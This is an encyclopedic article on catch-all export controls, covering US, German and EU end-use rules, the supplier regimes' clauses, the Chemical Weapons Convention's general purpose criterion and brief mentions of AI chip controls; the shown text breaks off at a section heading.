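# Catch-all export controls and their use for AI: end-use and end-user rules alongside technical control lists

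## Control lists, technical parameters and catch-all rules

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. Most start from a control list, a published list of items that need a licence. An entry usually covers items that exceed a technical parameter, which is a measurable value such as speed, purity or computing performance. A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use or user. The United States wrote its first catch-all rules in the early 1980s to counter foreign nuclear weapons programmes. Governments now also apply tests of use and user to AI chips, rented computing power and AI models.

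### Licences and dual-use items

An export licence is a government's permission for an export that the law would otherwise forbid. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues licences under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). European Union law calls them "authorisations". The most common kind in Europe allows one exporter to send one or more items to one end user outside the Union for up to two years. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's official summary of its rules, the applicant must give the authorities complete information, above all on the end user, the destination and the use of the item, and must keep its commercial records for five years. Most trade needs no licence. In such cases, a US exporter enters the code NLR, for "no license required", in its electronic export filing and ships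 the goods.

Most of the items in question are "dual-use". The European Union's regulation (2021) defines these as items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes, including anything usable for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. The definition covers pumps, computers, alloys and engineering drawings. The term "export" is just as broad, and includes emailing a controlled drawing to a customer abroad or describing its contents to them over the telephone.

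Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, traces the difficulty with such goods to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who sorted cargoes into those useful only in war, those of no use in war, and those useful in both war and peace. Grotius made control of the third group depend on the state of the war, so inspecting the cargo was not enough to decide whether to control it.

### Lists and parameters

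Most entries on national control lists come from four supplier regimes, informal groups of states that agree on lists and guidelines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which seven supplier states founded after India's first nuclear test in 1974, covers nuclear items and dual-use goods that could help make a nuclear weapon. The Australia Group, formed in 1985 after chemical weapons appeared in the Iran–Iraq War, does the same for chemical and biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 covers missiles, drones and related technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in operation since 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods with conventional military uses. None of the four regimes is based on a binding treaty, and each member state uses its own law to carry out what the group has agreed (Brockmann 2019, *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*).

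Technical parameters keep control lists short enough to be workable. Brockmann describes them as a way to confine controls to the transfers that matter and to limit the damage to competitiveness. The best-known parameter is in the missile regime, whose members have committed to refuse, in all but exceptional cases, transfers of any delivery system able to carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Parameters of this kind require detailed drafting. BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, part of the EAR, defines even "accuracy", as the greatest deviation of an indicated value from an accepted standard, so that a manufacturer and a licensing officer reading the same test report should reach the same answer.

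A buyer can also exploit the certainty of a fixed technical threshold. A frequency converter changes the frequency of an electrical supply and so sets the speed of a motor. Factories use converters to run pumps, spindles and textile machines, and enrichment plants use them to spin the centrifuges that separate uranium. Suppose a list covers converters that reach 1,000 hertz or more (a round number invented for this example), and a manufacturer sells a model that stops at 950. That model needs no licence. A centrifuge running on it turns about 5 per cent more slowly and separates less uranium, but the buyer can install more centrifuges. The sale need not look suspicious, since the manufacturer may have chosen 950 hertz because its textile customers want no more, or because it prefers to sell without paperwork. The enrichment plant also needs cable, ordinary valves and air conditioning, which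 nobody would think of listing.

Regulators could lower the threshold to 900 hertz, but they would then be licensing many more textile mills, and the next model might stop at 890 hertz. According to the teaching text *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, all the regimes adopted catch-all controls because buyers could turn to items that no list yet covered or that fell just under a listed value.

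### The catch-all as a decision procedure

Purpose matters in every licensing decision, including those on listed items. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, the online text of the EAR's nuclear rule, lists what US officials consider when they review an application under that rule: whether the item suits the stated use, whether that use suits the customer, whether the customer has a history of clandestine buying, and how great the risk of diversion is. So for a listed item, the technical parameter determines only whether officials review the sale, and they then examine its purpose. Under a catch-all rule, purpose also determines whether the sale needs a licence, and the exporter has to judge it first.

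Exporters face much the same questions in most systems, though the consequences differ. These are the questions under the US nuclear rule and the EU's general catch-all.

| Question | US rule on nuclear end uses | EU dual-use regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the item on the control list? | If yes, the need for a licence depends on the item and the destination. Listed or not, the exporter goes on to the next question. | If yes, the exporter needs a licence. If no, it goes on. |
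| Does the exporter know of a controlled use? | If yes, it must obtain a licence. | If yes, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. |
| Does it have reason to know or suspect one? | Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so it must obtain a licence. | The answer depends on the member state. |
| Has the government told it of a risk? | If yes, it must obtain a licence. | If yes, it must obtain a licence. |
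| No to every question | It may ship, unless some other rule applies. | It may ship, unless some other rule applies. |

The US and EU rules differ in the uses they control. The US rule covers nuclear explosives and certain nuclear facilities, and exempts listed countries. Separate US rules cover missiles and chemical and biological weapons. The EU article covers all of these weapons together, as well as military uses in countries under an arms embargo and parts for military goods already exported illegally.

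The reach of these rules depends heavily on what it means to "know". The EAR definition covers both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability", which officials may infer from an exporter's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. An exporter that strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids learning more therefore has knowledge in the legal sense. EU law treats awareness and suspicion separately. An exporter anywhere in the Union that is aware of a controlled use must notify the authorities, but each member state chooses whether "grounds for suspecting" such a use should also create a licence requirement. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), fifteen of the 27 member states have adopted the suspicion test, Belgium has adopted it in Flanders and Wallonia only, and eleven, including Germany, France and the Netherlands,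 have not. An Italian manufacturer with doubts about our converter buyer would therefore need a licence, while a German competitor with the same doubts would not need one under this clause unless it became aware of the controlled use or the government intervened.

Governments can intervene when they know more about a transaction than the seller does. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter to notify it that a specific transaction now needs a licence. Under the nuclear rule, BIS can do this if there is an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, a nuclear activity, which is a lower bar than proof that the diversion will happen. Officials may give the notice orally if they follow up in writing within two working days. The EU wording is similarly loose, since the authorities need only inform the exporter that the goods "are or may be intended" for a controlled use. A US exporter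 that has received no letter must still act on its own knowledge.

None of this amounts to a ban. An exporter that applies may get its licence, if the officials find the buyer's account convincing.

### Red flags

BIS publishes a list of "red flags", circumstances that should make a seller suspicious of a foreign customer's intentions. Examples include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer offering cash for a very expensive machine that buyers normally finance, a customer turning down routine installation and training, and paperwork that gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. The current list has 29 entries, the last of which is suspended, and many of the later ones concern advanced chips.

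A seller that sees a red flag has to ask questions and weigh the answers alongside its other information. If the explanation resolves its doubts, it may go ahead. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, normally in a licence application. If it goes ahead despite its doubts, the authorities may later treat it as having known. BIS also warns against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning what the product is for. Such a policy does not protect the seller and usually counts against it when penalties are decided.

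Where there are no red flags, the seller has no general duty under the guidance to check the customer's claims and may rely on them. If the converter buyer claims to run a textile mill, orders a number of converters that a mill could use and accepts the installation visit, the seller has met its legal obligations.

### Catch-alls, end-use rules on listed items, and named end users

People often use "catch-all" for any export rule that refers to a use or a user, but these rules have different gaps.

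A catch-all in the strict sense applies to unlisted items. The EU article fits this definition fully because it covers only goods outside the Union's list.

An end-use rule may instead apply to items that are already listed. Many listed items can be exported to many countries without a licence, and such a rule restores the requirement when the items are for a particular purpose. For example, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced computing items in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. This requirement is based on use, but a technical parameter still determines which chips count as advanced. Similarly, an end-use rule on listed frequency converters would not cover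 the 950-hertz model. The US nuclear rule does not have this gap, because it applies to both listed and unlisted items.

Lists of named end users are simpler to apply, because the government has already judged the company and the exporter compares names. The US version is the Entity List. China also has a list. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing listed 16 American entities in April 2025 and barred dual-use exports to them, and that in November 2026 it extended a suspension of those measures by two months, during which exporters may apply for licences. The weakness of such lists is that a company can reappear under another name, so one of the BIS red flags is a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a listed entity. In September 2025 BIS also extended its end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed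 companies, but it soon suspended the change, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

In practice the categories overlap. Brian Nilsson (2000), then a senior export policy analyst at the Commerce Department, explained in his speech *"Catch All" Controls* that once the government had published an entity's name, exporters counted as informed about it. A named list can thus serve as an "is informed" letter to all exporters.

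### Checking the item or checking the buyer

Evans holds that any export control system assumes that the state can define the items, knows from whom to withhold them, and can actually control their transfer. A list of technical parameters relies mainly on defining the items, while a catch-all rule relies mainly on knowing the buyer.

When a control is defined by a technical parameter, a manufacturer can test a converter on the bench and a customs laboratory can repeat the test, without either knowing anything about the customer. An exporter can tell whether it will need a licence before it signs a contract, and its competitor in another regime member state should be working from the same threshold. But engineers can design products to fall just outside the threshold. Thresholds are also slow to change because the regimes decide by consensus, and new technologies may have no agreed technical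 standard on which to base a parameter.

Catch-all rules test the purpose of an export, so a buyer cannot avoid them by keeping a product below a technical threshold. Redesigning the converter does not help the enrichment plant if the seller knows where it is going. But the buyer controls most of the evidence about its own plans and has reason to hide them, perhaps behind a trading company in a third country, and the seller wants the sale. *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* points out that catch-alls therefore depend heavily on government intelligence and exporters' diligence. They are also less predictable, because two firms selling the same product to the same customer can have different obligations if one knows something about the customer's plans that the other does not. Nilsson, who was defending the American system to an audience he hoped would copy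 it, conceded that it had at times burdened government and industry.

Nilsson also said that in 2000, over 95 per cent of US exports were items subject to the EAR but absent from the control list. It is unclear from the speech whether that was a share of value or of shipments, and the list has changed a good deal since, so the figure may be out of date. Even as a rough estimate, it means that the catch-alls covered almost all US exports on paper, while licensing officers saw only the few unlisted sales that a worried exporter brought to them or that intelligence had already flagged.

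## The first catch-all controls, 1980s to 1995

For most of the Cold War, Western export controls mainly targeted the Soviet bloc. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the bloc, and they soon applied similar controls to China. Control lists suited this purpose fairly well because the Soviet armed forces wanted equipment close to the best that Western industry could make, and engineers can describe such equipment by its performance. But a state building its first nuclear weapon or a nerve-gas plant can often use much less advanced goods.

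According to Nilsson, US officials saw in the 1970s that their export controls could not stop foreign buyers from using common items to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons (weapons of mass destruction, or WMD). The US control system was one of the broadest in the world, but these items normally needed no licence.

### The US nuclear rule

The US government responded in the early 1980s with a rule limited to nuclear uses. Its aim was to deny exports to any end user, or for any end use, connected directly or indirectly with the manufacture of nuclear weapons, reactors or fuel. Including reactors and fuel made the rule easier to apply, because the same enrichment plant can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. An exporter that knew its goods were going to such a plant did not have to work out which one the customer intended to make.

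The rule covered nuclear uses but not other weapons. A US firm needed a licence to export unlisted valves that it knew were going to a foreign enrichment plant, but generally not if it knew they were going to a nerve-gas plant. The United States took about ten years to close this gap.

### Iraq and Rabta

Before and during the Gulf War of 1991, Nilsson said, the US government discovered that Iraq had used "low-level dual-use items" to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Aoi (2016), a trade-control adviser at the Japanese trading house Mitsui, writes in the survey *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* that the war also exposed destabilising exports to the region from Britain, Germany and France.

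Gaps in the lists explain only some of these sales. In the 1980s, British companies including Matrix Churchill, an English machine-tool maker, sold arms and dual-use goods to Iraq with their own government's endorsement. A catch-all would have done little to stop them, since the same government would have decided whether to license the sales. The affair led to a public inquiry under Lord Justice Scott, who reported in February 1996. He criticised the statute behind British controls, a 1939 emergency act that did not indicate what the controls were for and left Parliament unable to scrutinise the orders ministers made under it.

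In the German scandal, a chemical company from Lahr called Imhausen-Chemie organised much of the supply for a plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, in the 1980s. Libya described the plant as a pharmaceutical factory but used it to make chemical weapons. The reactors, pumps and pipework are much the same whether a plant produces medicines or mustard gas. Imhausen disguised the project as a drugs factory in Hong Kong, so some of its suppliers had papers showing a harmless product and destination. When US officials made the affair public around the start of 1989, the West German government at first denied having evidence against the company, then had to withdraw the denial. In June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced the company's former head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison.

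Poor enforcement was at least as much to blame for Rabta as gaps in the control lists, though the case is often cited to show that lists were not enough. Aoi describes the German exports to Iraq and Libya as illegal at the time and reports that critics at home and abroad attacked Germany's "poorly enforced" controls. A catch-all would have widened the range of sales that needed a licence and made the exporter's knowledge an element of the offence. Officials in Bonn would still have needed another way to learn that the factory in Hong Kong did not exist.

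### The Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative

In December 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration launched the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI), and the Commerce Department wrote it into its regulations in 1991. The initiative extended the approach of the nuclear rule to chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

Nilsson's explanation of the policy's origin, which centres on Iraq, is more convincing than Aoi's. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and American troops were already in the Gulf when the policy was launched. Aoi attributes the policy to the collapse of the Soviet Union and the fear that weapons technology would leak out of the former Soviet bloc, but the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, a year after the launch. Worry about Soviet stockpiles and scientists may well have helped to keep the policy in place afterwards.

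Nilsson divided the initiative into three parts. The "know" standard was the broadest and applied to both listed and unlisted items. An exporter with "reason to believe" that its goods would serve a WMD programme had to apply for a licence, even if it was not certain. Nilsson conceded that this requirement made catch-all controls hard for companies.

The "is informed" process grew out of exporters' complaints, when the new regulations came in, that they did not know which end users and end uses worried the government. Officials from several agencies therefore began to review proposed sales and warn exporters about the risky ones. Often an exporter asked Commerce about a particular customer and received a letter in reply. The "is informed" letter thus started largely as a service to industry, because a company unsure whether it met the "reason to believe" standard could ask a body with access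 to intelligence. Nilsson called the process a subset of the "know" provision and said that the regulations did not codify it. The 1991 text did contain an "is informed" clause, so the remark probably refers to the review procedure behind the letters.

The remaining part of the initiative applied to people, while the rest of the EAR applied to items, chiefly those in the United States or of American origin. The item-based rules would not have covered an American engineer who took a job commissioning a chemical weapons plant with German reactors and Japanese instruments, because no American goods would have changed hands. The US-person rule closed this gap by restricting US persons' "knowing" assistance or support for WMD activities. The term "US persons" covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, as well as anyone in the United States. The rule also barred them from exporting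 or transferring any item for use in a proliferation activity, wherever the item came from.

### How officials reviewed applications

Licence applications prompted by a catch-all entered the same queue as those prompted by the list. Commerce referred them to other agencies, most often the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and the intelligence agencies took part in many cases. Besides the questions about suitability and diversion that the nuclear rule still contains, Nilsson listed several considerations: how much the item could contribute to a weapons programme, whether the buyer's side had given assurances, the licensing records of the applicant and the end user, and the importing country's standing on non-proliferation. By 2000 a statute and an executive order of December 1995 governed the procedure.

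Before that order, the division of power between the agencies was disputed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study by a research agency of the US Congress, reports critics' claims that Commerce had approved licences which other departments would have blocked if given the chance. Others replied that Commerce had followed the law and policy guidance of the day. Some reformers wanted Commerce to refer every application with military relevance to the Defense Department, while advocates of a faster process feared that licence decisions would be delayed "to death". The study concluded that several agencies could review applications thoroughly in a reasonable time if each had enough staff and a deadline, with a default decision if it missed the deadline.

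The study was harsher about checks outside Washington. Commerce could check a buyer before granting a licence and visit it after shipment, but the office found that these checks had been underfunded and "poorly planned and executed". This mattered especially for catch-all cases, where the main issue was who the buyer was and what it planned to do. The office also reported that enforcement officials were considering whether US census figures on the types and quantities of goods going to a country could reveal purchases for a weapons programme, but Commerce lacked the resources to pursue the idea properly.

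### Fewer licences after the Cold War

Western governments were meanwhile shortening their control lists. In the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, Congress told the executive branch to drop many national security controls that the United States applied alone, and exempted foreign-made products with 25 per cent or less controlled American content from re-export controls. By the autumn of 1993, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, even the Defense Department seems to have agreed with Commerce that the control thresholds for computers were unrealistically low, though under earlier administrations it had been less willing than others to approve some exports. COCOM dissolved in March 1994, and in October 1995 President Clinton greatly relaxed the controls on high-performance computers.

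The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999, a fall of more than 92 per cent. Nilsson attributed the fall to the decontrols that came with the end of the Cold War. A licensing officer in 1980 had some chance of noticing a strange order among the routine ones, but by 1999 most such orders reached an officer only if the exporter had doubts or the government was already watching the buyer. Nilsson presented EPCI as a way to let American companies compete more freely abroad while the government kept control over the small number of sales that might contribute to a weapons programme.

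### The German rules

Germany tightened its law in 1990 and again in 1992. Aoi reports that the government sharply increased penalties, widened the scope of the controls, required companies to build strict internal compliance systems, and made top managers legally responsible for their firms' exports. The last change was directly relevant to cases like Imhausen's, where the head of the company had the knowledge, not the shipping department.

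Germany's catch-all, Section 5c of the Foreign Trade and Payments Regulation, required a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knew they were meant for arms production in one of a published list of countries. It was wider than the American rules in covering conventional arms as well as WMD, but narrower in applying only to the listed countries and only when the exporter knew of the intended use, rather than suspected it. Germany's counterpart to the US-person rule, a law of November 1990, made it a crime to help develop or produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it also applied to German citizens abroad.

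### Article 4 of the 1994 EU regulation

Germany's neighbours had an interest in these rules because the European single market was removing controls on trade between member states. If goods could move freely inside the Community, a buyer could route an order through whichever country had the weakest export law. Governments began negotiating a common system in 1991 and agreed on one in June 1994. The result was the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994), dated 19 December and applied from 1 July 1995. The member states insisted on choosing the listed items themselves, as a strategic matter, and put the list in a separate decision, but they put the catch-all in Article 4 of the regulation.

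Its three triggers were close to those of the present EU regulation: notice from the authorities, the exporter's awareness and, where national law provided for it, suspicion. The controlled uses were limited to WMD and the missiles that deliver them, but they included activities from development and production to storage, detection and dissemination.

The notice from the authorities worked in much the same way on both sides of the Atlantic. The differences lay in what exporters had to do with their own information:

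| What the exporter has | United States, from 1991 | Germany, Section 5c | EU regulation, from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Must apply for a licence | Must apply for a licence | Must notify; the authorities decide |
| Reason to believe or suspect | Must apply for a licence if there is "reason to believe" | No duty | Must notify only if national law so provides |

The European design was easier on the exporter, which could report what it knew and leave the judgement to officials. It was also looser, because Article 4 set no deadline for the authorities' decision and did not expressly require that the goods be held in the meantime. The regulation left member states to set the penalties and to define the offence when an exporter failed to report what it knew.

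Article 4 did not cover some activities that the American rules did. The US nuclear rule covered reactors and fuel, while Article 4 covered only weapons and missiles. The regulation defined "export" as a customs procedure for goods, so it did not apply to a fax of engineering drawings or a consultant's visit, and it had no equivalent of the US-person rule. The Union did not add controls on electronic transfers of technology, or a catch-all for military end uses, until 2000.

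Article 5 allowed member states to go further and prohibit, or require a licence for, exports of any unlisted dual-use goods, provided that they notified the Commission and the other states. They could also keep existing measures, so Germany could retain its own rules. To cover exports routed through a neighbour, another article allowed a member state to require a licence for goods going to another member state if the seller knew that they would leave the Community unprocessed and that their export would need a licence.

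### Objections and answers

Exporters complained mainly that the American rules were uncertain. The government responded with the "is informed" process, "Know Your Customer" guidance and lists of red flags. Some in Congress wanted it to publish a regular bulletin for exporters on proliferation risks. The Office of Technology Assessment saw a case for sharing more information about suspect buyers, since companies had given the government important leads in the past. But disclosure could expose intelligence sources or spoil an investigation, and publishing a mistaken suspicion would be unjust to an innocent company. The office also examined a much simpler option for relieving industry, which was to abolish the "knows, is informed, or has reason to know" tests and so remove both the catch-all and the uncertainty it caused.

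The Office of Technology Assessment found that the burden of export controls fell mainly on the companies that made the controlled goods, and that neither this burden nor the benefit to security was easy to measure. It urged the government to collect better data on what the controls cost. It thought controls could make a weapons programme more expensive and give other policies more time to work, but that none of its proposed improvements was a "magic bullet".

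The most damaging objection was that foreign competitors could fill the orders American firms refused. The United States was the only producer of very few of the technologies that a weapons programme needs, and of an even smaller share of the unlisted goods that a catch-all covers. If an American firm turned down an order for ordinary pumps, the buyer could go to a European or Japanese firm, so the refusal lost the American firm a sale without slowing the weapons programme much. Industry wanted firm legal limits on controls that the United States imposed alone. The Office of Technology Assessment preferred a general presumption against such controls, with room for exceptions and a duty to report to Congress on the reasons for them, their results and their costs.

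The US government responded by persuading other suppliers to adopt catch-alls too. The European Union did so in 1994 and Japan in 1996, and in 2000 Nilsson was still urging "all responsible countries" to follow. But countries with the same rules could still make different licensing decisions. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed to tell one another when they refused a licence, so that a rival would not make the sale instead, but the arrangement that the Office of Technology Assessment described covered listed items. The EU regulation went further and required national authorities to inform one another of refusals, with no exception for unlisted goods. Even so, Aoi found in 2016 that member states shared too little information, and that one would sometimes license a sale to a customer another had already refused.

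## Purpose tests in treaties and supplier regimes, 1993 to 2004

A national catch-all could not stop a buyer from taking its order to a country without one. From 1993, governments also wrote purpose tests into a chemical weapons treaty, the guidelines of three supplier regimes and a UN Security Council resolution.

### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Defining those weapons only by a list of banned chemicals would not have worked. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, but manufacturers now need it to make plastics, so banning it would have harmed a large legal industry. Chemists can also invent poisons that are not yet on any list.

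Article II therefore defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical, or a precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control.

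The condition on types and quantities makes the test easier to apply, because officials can measure a stockpile but can rarely prove what a government intends. A defence laboratory may hold a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks. Five tonnes would be a chemical weapon even if the laboratory's director said it was for research, because testing gas masks does not require that much.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had a similar test for germs and toxins, but no list of agents and no inspectorate. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention kept the test and added a list of chemicals and an inspectorate.

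### What inspectors check

An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts certain chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene. The schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors look for. They do not define what counts as a chemical weapon, so an unscheduled chemical can be one.

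Chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water, is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the convention's inspections, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of it on the town of Saraqib in February 2018. Chlorine held for such an attack is a chemical weapon because of its intended use. A month later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which was also unscheduled at the time. The parties agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, with effect from June 2020, but any stock held for poisoning people was already a chemical weapon.

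Routine declarations and inspections depend mainly on the schedules and on quantities. A government must declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and inspectors may visit the site if it makes more than 200 tonnes. For Schedule 2, the declaration threshold ranges from one kilogram to one tonne, depending on the chemical. Governments must also declare sites that synthesise more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals a year, or more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical if it contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. When inspectors visit these sites, however, they check in particular that no Schedule 1 chemicals are being made. The rule for unscheduled organic chemicals does not cover factories that produce chlorine, because chlorine contains no carbon.

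The convention prohibits much more than its inspectors routinely check. A party that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, but no party did so in the convention's first 25 years. In practice, enforcement of the purpose test depends mostly on national police, customs and intelligence services. The test still has a legal effect, because a government caught with an unlisted poison cannot use its absence from the list as a defence.

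The criterion also affects exports, because Article I forbids parties to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, and a drum of unscheduled precursor bound for a nerve-gas programme counts as a chemical weapon. But the convention contains no licensing procedure for unscheduled chemicals. The criterion also does not apply to equipment such as the pumps and reactor vessels that went to the Libyan plant at Rabta, because they are not chemicals. A government that knowingly allowed such exports would probably still breach the separate ban on assisting a weapons programme. The convention leaves it to national law to set out when an exporter should stop a sale and ask the authorities.

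### The regimes adopt catch-all clauses

The supplier regimes began to fill this gap in 2002. The Australia Group announced its first formal guidelines in *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, a statement from its meeting in Paris on 3–6 June that year. The statement described the guidelines' catch-all as the first in any regime's public guidelines. The group then had 33 member countries, plus the European Commission.

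At the same meeting, the members tightened the control list by lowering the licensing threshold for fermenters, which are vessels for growing bacteria, from 100 litres to 20 and adding eight toxins. An official quoted by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows these negotiations, explained the longer list by saying that "a terrorist doesn't need to get the worst of the worst". The same reasoning supports a catch-all, since a group satisfied with a crude weapon can also buy several 19-litre fermenters, which fall below the threshold.

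The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) followed at its September 2003 meeting in Buenos Aires, according to its *Press Statement September 26, 2003* (2003). The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its clause at its 2004 meeting in Göteborg, according to the group's own history, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The group's members notified the IAEA of the new paragraph in diplomatic notes of 25 October 2004, which the agency's *Сообщения, полученные от некоторых государств-членов* (2005) reproduces in Russian. The Wassenaar Arrangement took a narrower step in 2003, with a statement on unlisted items for certain military uses.

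Most of these governments already had the catch-all controls they were promising. By 1999, the United States, Japan, Australia, Argentina, Russia and the 15 countries then in the European Union all had them. That makes at least 20 of the 33 members of the missile regime in 2003. The clauses mattered more for the remaining members and for outside countries that chose to follow the guidelines.

Accounts of this period often point to the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The teaching text *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* credits the network's exposure with building support for reform of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and for the Security Council's resolution. The exposure cannot explain the clauses that the Australia Group and the missile regime had already adopted, citing terrorism,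 because it followed the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in October 2003.

### The wording compared

The three clauses are similar in outline but differ in detail. The comparison below uses the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, and the nuclear group's rules for dual-use goods as printed in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019).

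| | Australia Group | Missile Technology Control Regime | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | June 2002 | September 2003 | May 2004 |
| Controlled use | Chemical or biological weapons activities | Delivery systems for WMD, other than manned aircraft | A "nuclear explosive activity" |
| Commitment | Members "will ensure" that their rules contain the clause | Members "will" provide for it | Members "should ensure" that their law contains it |
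| Government tells the exporter that items "may be intended" for the use | Licence required | Licence required | Licence required if items "are or may be intended" for the use; the clause does not specify who must know |
| Exporter is aware of the use | Must notify; the authorities decide | Must notify, as far as national export controls allow; the authorities decide | As above |
| Exporter only suspects the use | No duty | No duty | As above |

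The Australia Group and missile clauses closely follow the EU regulation of 1994. The nuclear clause also began as an EU proposal, but it is shorter and leaves out the procedure. A government could satisfy it with either the European procedure or the stricter American one.

The nuclear clause is surprisingly narrow. A "nuclear explosive activity" means work on a nuclear explosive device or its parts, from research to maintenance. Under the same guidelines, members should also refuse sales of listed goods to fuel-cycle plants outside IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspections and material accounts, but the catch-all does not cover those plants. Suppose a firm learns that the 950-hertz converters from our earlier example are going to an uninspected enrichment plant. To bring the sale under the clause, its government has to conclude that the plant's uranium is or may be meant for a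 bomb. Few officials would find this hard to conclude, partly because of the words "may be". The American nuclear rule, which also covers reactor fuel, does not require that conclusion.

The missile clause has a similar limit. The Buenos Aires statement described it as covering items "destined for missile programs", but the guidelines mention only systems for delivering WMD. A rocket programme that a government believes to be purely conventional falls outside the clause.

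### What the clauses leave to governments

None of the clauses defines "aware", so the texts are compatible with both the broad American standard of knowledge and the narrower German one. A member may also add a duty to report mere suspicions. Like the EU regulation of 1994, the guidelines leave penalties to governments and set no deadline for officials to respond to a notification.

The clauses also give little guidance on whether to grant a licence. They commit a member to require one for an unlisted item in the stated circumstances, but the detailed criteria for refusal are written for listed items. The Australia Group, for example, commits its members to deny a transfer if they judge that "controlled items" are meant for a weapons programme or that there is a significant risk of diversion. No matching sentence covers unlisted goods caught by the catch-all. A government that has stopped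 a sale of such goods will usually refuse it, but the clauses do not oblige it to.

The Australia Group went further on sales of whole plants. Under its guidelines, exporters should not get around the list by supplying a whole plant, of any scale, designed to produce a weapons agent or a listed precursor. The provision fits a plant like Rabta, but it does not help when a supplier is deceived about the plant's purpose.

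### Refusals and the "no undercut" rule

When the Nuclear Suppliers Group introduced notices of refused dual-use exports in 1992, its members also agreed not to approve such a transfer without first consulting the member that had refused it. They may still approve the sale after consulting. The Australia Group's version, called a "no undercut policy", applies to a sale "essentially identical" to the refused one, meaning the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, sold to the same consignee.

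Unlisted items get much weaker treatment. The Australia Group's guidelines expressly exclude refusals under national catch-alls from the no-undercut policy and only encourage members to exchange information about them. The nuclear group's clause similarly encourages sharing. Its Russian version appears to garble this, since it refers to refusals to apply the catch-all principle, where the English refers to "'catch-all' denials". The missile guidelines include only a general promise to exchange relevant information "as necessary and appropriate".

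One reason for the exclusion is probably that a no-undercut rule depends on licence applications. If Germany refuses to license a listed converter and the buyer turns to a Japanese manufacturer, that firm must also apply for a licence, and Japanese officials can look up the German refusal. But if the buyer orders the unlisted 950-hertz model, the Japanese firm may know nothing about the buyer and ship without applying, so officials have no application to consult Germany about. They can step in only if they have already heard of the refusal and warn the firm. For unlisted goods, sharing information about refusals therefore matters more than the duty to consult, but the regimes made that sharing optional.

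Governments also have reasons to keep catch-all refusals quiet, because these often reveal that an intelligence service knew what the customer was planning. Refusing a listed item may reveal only that an official doubted the customer. Nearly 50 governments belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including Russia, China and the United States, and few of them would reveal an intelligence source to all the others.

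### Consensus and non-binding guidelines

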